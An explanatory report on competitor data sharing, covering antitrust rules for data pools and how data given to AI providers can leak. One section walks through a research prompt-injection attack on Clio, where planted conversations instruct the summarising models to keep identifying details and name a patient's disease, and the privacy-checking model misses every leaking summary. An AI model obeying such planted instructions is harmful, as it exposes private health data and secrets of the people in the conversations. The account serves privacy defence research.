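An age rule protects a fact only if the fact changes over time. If a firm's price moves by about 2 in a typical month, up or down at random, a three-month-old price is typically off by 2 × √3, or about 3.5. A year-old price is off by about 7. A rival who wants to slightly undercut the firm next week can't rely on either old price.

Contract prices go out of date much more slowly. If every customer signs a one-year contract at a fixed price and the signing dates are spread evenly over the year, three-quarters of the prices from three months ago are still in force. The RealPage decree deals with this problem by banning data from active leases.

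The European Commission's guidelines on cooperation between competitors, revised in 2023, set no single age limit. Whether information counts as historic depends on the market, including how often firms renegotiate prices. For example, data can count as historic if it is several times older than the typical contract, which means several years old where contracts last one year. The guidelines also have no equivalent of the five-contributor and 25 percent rules. Aggregated data raises less concern if it is difficult to recognize any one company in it. This approach suits different industries better than a fixed three-month rule, but it gives companies no fixed numbers for checking their compliance.

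Neither approach hides habits, such as how firms react to a price cut. Suppose the observer in the second pool cuts its price from 100 to 96, and the average for that month falls from 101 to 97.8. The observer has 20 percent of sales, so its own cut explains 0.2 × 4 = 0.8 of the fall. The remaining 2.4 means its rivals, with 80 percent of sales, cut their prices by an average of 3. The observer may not learn this until months later, but can still use it the next time it considers a cut.

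One episode is weak evidence because all the firms may have been responding to cheaper feed. With dozens of episodes and data on costs, a learning system could more reliably distinguish reactions to costs from reactions to rivals. It could also detect whether rivals react faster in summer, or only to cuts above a certain size. A rival's habits can change, for example when it hires a new sales director or buys new pricing software. But a firm that has matched cuts for years will probably match the next one, and a competitor that knows this has less reason to cut.

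A three-month delay may also be too short to undermine a cartel. In the earlier example of five firms that had agreed on a high price, cheating paid only if it went undetected for more than six months. If a firm starts cheating on June 1, June's data can appear in a report once September has ended. By then, the firm has earned an extra $60,000 a month for four months, or $240,000. The price war that follows costs it $360,000, so it would still do better to keep to the agreement. With a 12-month delay, the firm could gain at least $720,000 before the report exposed it. To undermine a cartel, the delay would need to be longer than cheating takes to become profitable, which depends on the market.

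### From limits on statistics to limits on use

The two recent decrees combine these rules in different ways.

| | Safety zone, withdrawn in 2023 | Agri Stats decree, proposed | RealPage decree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal effect | The agencies wouldn't normally sue anyone who met the conditions | Binds one vendor | Binds one vendor |
| Limit on any one source's influence | At least five contributors, none above 25% | At least three processors, none above 70%, in reports that cover half or more of a market segment's sales | Models can't learn geographic effects narrower than a state |
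| Age of data | More than three months | At least 45 days on average, and 90 days since any production decision | At least 12 months for training, and not from active leases |
| Protection of identity | Recipients can't identify a provider's prices or pay | Reports neither name nor count participants | Landlords can't see competitors' nonpublic data, even anonymized, with a narrow exception |
| Limit on use | Surveys of prices and pay allowed | No sales reports from Agri Stats | No competitors' nonpublic data when the software calculates a rent, with two exceptions |

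The Agri Stats decree has looser numerical limits than the old zone, but it bans sales reports, whereas the zone allowed competitors to exchange prices. That ban does more to stop the alleged harm than a stricter share cap would. The RealPage decree similarly relies mostly on restricting what the software may do with the data. Both decrees were negotiated for particular products, so other companies can't assume that the same limits would protect them.

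### Whether to bring the zone back

In December 2024 the agencies also withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors, which dated from 2000, and offered no replacement. The guidelines included a safety zone for collaborations whose members together held no more than 20 percent of the market. In *Justice Department and Federal Trade Commission Withdraw Guidelines for Collaboration Among Competitors* (2024), the agencies objected that such safe harbors had no basis in the antitrust statutes and that the guidelines didn't address artificial intelligence or algorithmic pricing.

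Under new leadership, the agencies asked the public in February 2026 what new guidelines should contain, with questions about algorithmic pricing and data sharing. Federal Trade Commission chairman Andrew Ferguson said the withdrawal had left millions of businesses "in the dark".

Several groups want a safety zone for shared data. ITIF's *Comments to the Department of Justice and Federal Trade Commission* (2026), from a technology policy think tank, proposes restoring the 1996 conditions as a minimum and adding wider protection for data that is aggregated, anonymized or old. It argues that no legal or economic development justified ending the zone. American Action Forum suggests a maximum share, a minimum number of firms, or both, along with a delay that depends on how often the underlying data appears. A varying delay would improve on a three-month delay for all data, but even a longer delay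 wouldn't hide firms' habits.

The International Center for Law & Economics' *ICLE Comments on DOJ/FTC Guidance on Business Collaborations* (2026) recommends safe harbors that cover sharing data to train AI. It argues that the main harm of unclear rules is that they deter collaboration, and cites reports that AI developers have held back from joint safety work because of antitrust concerns. It also points to the European Union's market-share thresholds, but those cover joint research and specialization agreements, not exchanges of prices. For pricing software, it recommends basing the guidelines on the RealPage decree's distinction between competitors' nonpublic data and data that is public or a company's own.

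The American Antitrust Institute, a nonprofit that favors vigorous enforcement, opposes every safe harbor. *AAI Comments on Revised Competitor Collaboration Guidelines* (American Antitrust Institute, 2026) argues that powerful firms will invest in ways to exploit their market power within any safe harbor the agencies create. The institute also doubts that enforcement deters useful collaboration, because customers and trading partners who benefit from a project have no reason to sue over it.

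The two sides disagree mainly about whether it is more common to scare companies away from harmless exchanges or to let harmful ones through. Neither side offers data on how often either happens in data pools. ITIF's claim that nothing relevant has changed is too strong, because it has become much easier to combine many statistics and identify records. The arithmetic supports the institute's warning, since a vendor could keep every figure within the old limits and still publish enough of them to reveal individual prices. But without a safety zone, a small trade association with a harmless wage survey has to pay a lawyer to interpret case law, while a large company can afford to take the risk.

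In the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (July 2026), former antitrust enforcers also called for new guidance. One wanted the 1996 conditions revived and updated. Another thought the agencies did not need fixed numbers if they explained the standards they would apply. As of early December 2026, there was no sign of a draft.

One such standard could limit how precisely the best-informed contributor can estimate a rival's figure using all past reports. It would catch the 70 percent firm and the price revealed by a change in shares, which a count of contributors misses. But the vendor would have to guess what each contributor already knows and how well its software predicts, and the rule would still reveal the rivals' average.

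## What protects someone who shares data with an AI system?

Someone who shares data with an AI system relies mostly on the provider's contract and on the barriers between its customers' accounts. Differential privacy can add a mathematical guarantee when thousands of people contribute, but with six competing firms, the noise it adds would ruin the result.

### How one customer's data can reach another

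Training is the most direct way for shared data to reach others, because a model trained on one customer's documents may reflect them in its answers to another. OpenAI (2026) says it doesn't train on business customers' data by default. Under the May 2025 version of its services agreement, OpenAI may not use their content to improve its services unless they explicitly agree. Anthropic "may not train models on Customer Content" under its commercial terms, according to ConductAtlas, a website that tracks such documents.

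Customers can give up this protection. OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance* says companies building on its models can choose to share data for training. Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms* describe a similar setting called Development Partner Mode. On personal Claude accounts, by contrast, Anthropic may train on a user's content unless the user opts out, and ConductAtlas' *Claude.ai Terms of Service* notes that the opt-out has exceptions.

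Many companies fine-tune a provider's model on their own records. OpenAI promises never to share a fine-tuned model with other customers or use it to train other models, as quoted in ConductAtlas' *OpenAI Enterprise Privacy*. Anthropic's terms likewise limit such training to the customer's own use. But the customer may be a software vendor that fine-tunes one model on six retailers' records and offers it to all six. The provider has then kept its promise, but each retailer can query a model trained on its rivals' records. Only the retailers' contracts with the vendor can prevent this.

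An AI system might also reveal one client's data in an answer to another, even if it was never trained on that data. Some systems save notes from past conversations, and others search a collection of documents and add relevant passages to the model's input. OpenAI gives each organization a dedicated workspace, and its *Managing data sharing and privacy in ChatGPT Business* says each user has a separate chat history and chooses what to share. A vendor loses much of the protection of separate workspaces if it puts all its clients' documents in one searchable collection. In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) cite earlier attacks that used planted instructions to find out whether a document was in such a collection, or to reconstruct its contents. Keeping a separate collection for each client is safer than instructing the model not to disclose other clients' documents, because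 the model can't reveal a passage it never receives.

An AI agent that works for competing clients creates a similar problem. Suppose a purchasing agency uses one agent to buy coffee for two supermarkets, and the first supermarket authorizes the agent to pay up to $4.20 a pound. If the agent remembers that limit, it may bid differently for the second supermarket, even if it never discloses the number. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026) make customers responsible for what their agents do and share, so the agency would have to keep the two clients' information separate. If a customer connects an outside app, OpenAI may also send the app some of the customer's content, which the app's own terms then govern.

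The provider's own staff can see some of the data too. OpenAI lets authorized employees and contractors access business data for purposes such as engineering support and investigating abuse. Anthropic may keep and review conversations with certain "Covered Models" even if it has promised the customer not to retain data.

### Publishing what people ask AI systems

Providers also analyze customers' conversations and publish the results. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe the system that Anthropic now calls Anthropic Insights. It works in five steps:

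1. A model answers a question about each conversation, such as what the user wants, and leaves out private details.
2. Software groups similar answers together.
3. It discards groups with too few conversations or accounts.
4. A model reads a sample of the answers in each remaining group and writes a short summary.
5. Another model rates each summary's privacy from 1 to 5, and the system removes those with low ratings.

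Analyzing 100,000 conversations this way costs about $49. In a test, Clio assigned 94 percent of 19,476 artificial conversations to the right category, compared with 5 percent for random guessing. Tamkin and colleagues checked the results from 5,000 real conversations and found no private information in the final summaries.

In 2026 Anthropic let three outside research groups use the system, each on about 250,000 conversations. The researchers saw only summaries and counts, and Anthropic's staff reviewed every summary first. Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) says the company excluded business accounts and treats exposing an organization's secret activities as a harm to prevent. But the rule on group size counts accounts, not employers, so a few hundred employees of one retailer could meet it with their personal accounts.

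Readers can also recover some of the hidden counts by subtraction. Anthropic considers this harmful only if it exposes something about an identifiable person, small group or organization.

### The attack on Clio

Annamalai and colleagues attacked a copy of Clio that they ran themselves. Their attacker knows a patient's age, sex and one symptom, and wants to learn the patient's disease from the published summaries. If the minimum group size is 50, the attacker submits 49 conversations that mention the known facts. These conversations also contain instructions for Clio's models to preserve those details and name the disease in the summary, a technique called *prompt injection*.

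If the patient's conversation joins the other 49, the group is just large enough for Clio to publish its summary. Otherwise, Clio discards the group. The attacker can therefore be confident that any disease in a summary matching the patient is the patient's.

The researchers hid 100 invented patients, one at a time, among 1,000 real conversations. When Claude models ran the system, the attacker named a disease for 17 patients and was right every time. An attacker who knew five symptoms succeeded with 26 patients, but with only 8 among 10,000 other conversations and 2 among 100,000, so the perfect accuracy in the largest test is based on two patients. In another test, the attack recovered secret software access keys from 56 of 100 conversations.

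Across four model families, the model that checks summaries for privacy flagged none of the 163 summaries from which the attacker had extracted a disease. It gave more than half of them the top privacy rating.

Anthropic accepts that planting conversations could work but considers it too difficult to be worthwhile, mainly because each study uses a random sample. Suppose a study includes one conversation in 1,000. An attacker would have to plant about 49,000 conversations to expect 49 in the sample, and the patient's own conversation would still have only a 1-in-1,000 chance of being included. Annamalai and colleagues reply that malicious users already submit enormous numbers of conversations. That addresses the number an attacker would have to plant, but not the small chance that the patient's conversation is sampled, so Anthropic seems right that the attack is a poor way to target a particular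 person. The experiments still show that Clio's automatic checks can fail once the conversations are in the sample.

Anthropic also hired privacy researchers at Imperial College London to attack the data from the three studies. In two weeks, with $1,000 of Claude credits, they couldn't identify any users, but they linked one summary to a popular open-source software project because the summary contained distinctive phrases. Anthropic plans to raise its minimum group sizes substantially. The researchers worked only from published material, so they didn't test planted conversations.

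OpenAI's system sorts conversations into predefined categories and publishes only results that cover at least 100 users, according to Annamalai and colleagues. Fixed categories leave less room for private details than free text does. The researchers argue that an attacker could still reach the 100-user minimum with planted accounts, but they didn't test this.

### Usage statistics with a guarantee

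*Urania* (Liu, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) describes a differentially private alternative built by Google researchers. The system adds noise when it groups the conversations and again when it counts their keywords. A model then writes each summary from the most common keywords, without access to the conversations. The guarantee therefore holds even if a model fails to follow its privacy instructions.

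Urania's privacy protection makes it miss rarer topics. With a total ε of about 17, Urania covered 72 percent of the topics that a similar system without privacy protection found. With a total ε of about 5, it covered 8 percent, and the number of groups fell from about 3,700 to 300. A language model that compared individual summaries still chose Urania's at least 62 percent of the time, so the remaining summaries may be readable.

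Urania's privacy guarantee applies to a single conversation. Under the simple group-privacy rule, the guarantee is 20 times weaker for someone who contributes 20 conversations, and a company that contributes thousands has practically none.

The attack on Clio succeeded less often against Urania, even when Urania added very little noise. At ε = 25, between 15 and 51 percent of the attacker's answers were right, depending on the models, compared with 100 percent for Clio. At ε = 50, 58 to 100 percent were right. Peter Kairouz co-wrote the papers on both the attack and Urania. *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses of LLM* (2026) reports that Google has since used Urania on real requests to create and edit images. Providers now have some choice of differentially private methods, and *SHIP* (2026) compares Urania with others.

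### What pooling can achieve

Sharing data is most useful when no contributor has enough cases of its own. In 2021, Dayan and colleagues reported in *Nature Medicine* that 20 institutions had jointly trained a model to predict how much oxygen COVID-19 patients would need. Each institution kept its own records. On average, the joint model's AUC, a standard measure of how well a model ranks patients by risk, was 16 percent higher than that of models trained at a single site. A year later, Pati and colleagues reported in *Nature Communications* on a model trained on brain scans from 71 sites. It was 33 percent better than a model trained on public data at outlining the part of a tumor that surgeons could target.

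Joint training can improve fraud detection because criminals who target one bank often try others. In 2025 the bank-messaging network Swift reported on trials with 13 banks, in which a jointly trained model was twice as good at spotting known frauds as one trained at a single institution. The transactions were artificial, so the gain may differ with real ones. Clio similarly uncovered a network of automated accounts producing spam, which no single conversation would have revealed.

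The case for benchmarking reports like Agri Stats' is less certain, because costs might have fallen without them. In the two-party experiments, joint training improved predictions by less than 6 percent.

Hospitals and banks also risk less by joining such pools than retailers do. A bank loses little when a rival catches more fraud, but a supermarket may lose customers if a rival learns how its customers respond to prices.

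### Six retailers and one demand model

Suppose a vendor wants to train a model on the sales records of six competing supermarket chains of equal size. The model would predict how much of each product a chain will sell at a given price, so the chain can order the right amount.

Chain F most wants to hide its customers' *price sensitivity*, the percentage by which sales of a product fall when its price rises by 1 percent. A rival that knows F's coffee buyers are very price-sensitive can expect to win many of them with a small price cut. The vendor has five ways to protect this secret.

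| Safeguard | Main cost | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| A separate model for each chain | Any accuracy gained by pooling | All six chains' records, to the vendor |
| Data at least 12 months old | Worse predictions for new products and changing tastes | F's price sensitivity and seasonal discounts |
| Noise that protects a whole chain | Most of the accuracy gained by pooling | A rough average for the market |
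| Limits on queries | Less freedom to test prices and products | Whatever ordinary forecasts reveal |
| A trial attack before release | Time and computing power to train many test models | Anything the test didn't look for |

The accuracy lost by using separate models depends on how similar the chains are. Suppose each chain can typically estimate its own sensitivity for coffee to within 0.5. If all six have the same true sensitivity, pooling their records reduces that error to 0.5/√6, or about 0.2. But then F has little to hide, since its rivals can learn its sensitivity by studying their own customers.

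If the chains typically differ from the average by 0.5, a pooled estimate is off by about √(0.2² + 0.5²) = 0.54 for any one chain, which is slightly worse than the chain's own estimate. A better model could combine what the chains have in common with how each one differs, but F wants to hide how it differs.

A delay protects next week's unannounced discount but not a habit, such as cutting coffee prices by 20 percent every March.

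Adding enough noise to protect a whole chain's data would cancel out the benefit of pooling. If sensitivity always lies between 1 and 3, protecting one of the six chains with ε = 1 takes Laplace noise of scale 2/6, or 0.33. Even if the six chains are identical, this noise raises the typical error of the pooled estimate from 0.2 to about 0.51, and a chain could do just as well using only its own data. A full model would need more noise because it has many such numbers to protect, and so would a model that the vendor retrains every month.

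A query limit would have to be very strict. The attacker in the two-party experiments needed only 1,000 predictions from the shared model, whereas a supermarket with 5,000 products needs at least 5,000 forecasts each time it orders. The vendor could instead restrict each chain to its own stores and round the forecasts to whole cases. Rounding would remove some of the detail that such an attack uses, but it might not stop a chain that had planted false records, because planted-data attacks can work with much less detail.

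The vendor can use everyone's records to run the trial attack. It trains some test models with F's records altered to make F's customers look more sensitive to price, and others with the opposite change. A simulated rival then tries to tell the two kinds apart, using the other five chains' data and records it has planted. If the rival guesses right in 50 of 100 trials, the attack has probably failed, though its true success rate could still be as high as 60 percent.

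The attack by Abascal and colleagues takes less computation because it needs no extra models. It could test whether the finished model reveals that F took part, but not whether it reveals how sensitive F's customers are.

The vendor's best option is probably to pool only what the chains don't mind sharing. For example, it could use all six sets of records to learn how hot weather affects ice cream sales, but estimate each chain's price sensitivity from that chain's records alone. Estimates of price sensitivity would still be poor for chains that sell little of a product. The vendor would also need to try attacking the shared part, because it could contain traces of customers' price sensitivity if a chain discounts ice cream in hot weeks.

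Hiding F's secret doesn't protect shoppers. All six chains could learn from a pooled model that people will pay more for coffee than any of them had thought, and raise their prices, much as pooled leases raised the rent in the invented renewal example. To prevent that, the chains would need a rule against using the model to set prices.

### What contracts and monitors can add

The vendor needs the chains' records to train the model, and differential privacy doesn't limit what the vendor can do with them. Secure computation could hide the records from the vendor, but it would make a trial attack harder. The chains' contracts can forbid the vendor from showing one chain's records to another or using them for anything except forecasts. Access limits reduce the number of people who could break these rules, and logs help identify who did. An outside monitor is useful because a chain can't inspect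 its rivals' records to check that the vendor treats everyone alike.

These measures are good at detecting unauthorized access, such as an account manager opening F's files while advising another chain. They are much worse at detecting what a rival chain infers from answers it was entitled to receive. A log of 5,000 forecasts looks the same whether the rival used them to order groceries or to study F. Once the rival has saved the answers, it can analyze them on its own computers, where the vendor keeps no logs.

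Security audits also wouldn't reveal whether a vendor's fine-tuned model exposes one client's price sensitivity to another. OpenAI, for example, will give a business customer its latest audit reports once a year, but those audits evaluate the company's security policies, procedures and controls. A monitor who reads the vendor's code could confirm that it never looks up F's current prices, but would need something like the trial attack to find out what the model had learned from F's old prices.

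Employees may notice misuse that auditors miss. According to Morrison Foerster, Daniel Glad of the Justice Department pointed out in September 2026 that engineers, salespeople and vendors may each know only part of how a pricing system works. This makes misuse harder for any one person to recognize, but it also means that more people could report something suspicious.

Ending a contract may not undo the sharing. OpenAI's agreement requires it to delete a customer's content within 30 days, with some exceptions. But a model trained on F's records still reflects them after the vendor deletes them. F's contract should therefore require the vendor to retire the model or retrain it without F's data.

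Compensation may also be small. OpenAI's agreement generally limits each side's liability to what the customer paid in the previous 12 months, even for a breach of confidentiality, unless there was gross negligence or willful misconduct. If the vendor pays OpenAI $200,000 a year and a leak on OpenAI's side costs F $10 million, the vendor could normally recover no more than $200,000. F has no contract with OpenAI, so it would have to claim against the vendor. It would also have to show that its rival learned the secret from the leak rather than from watching F's shelves.
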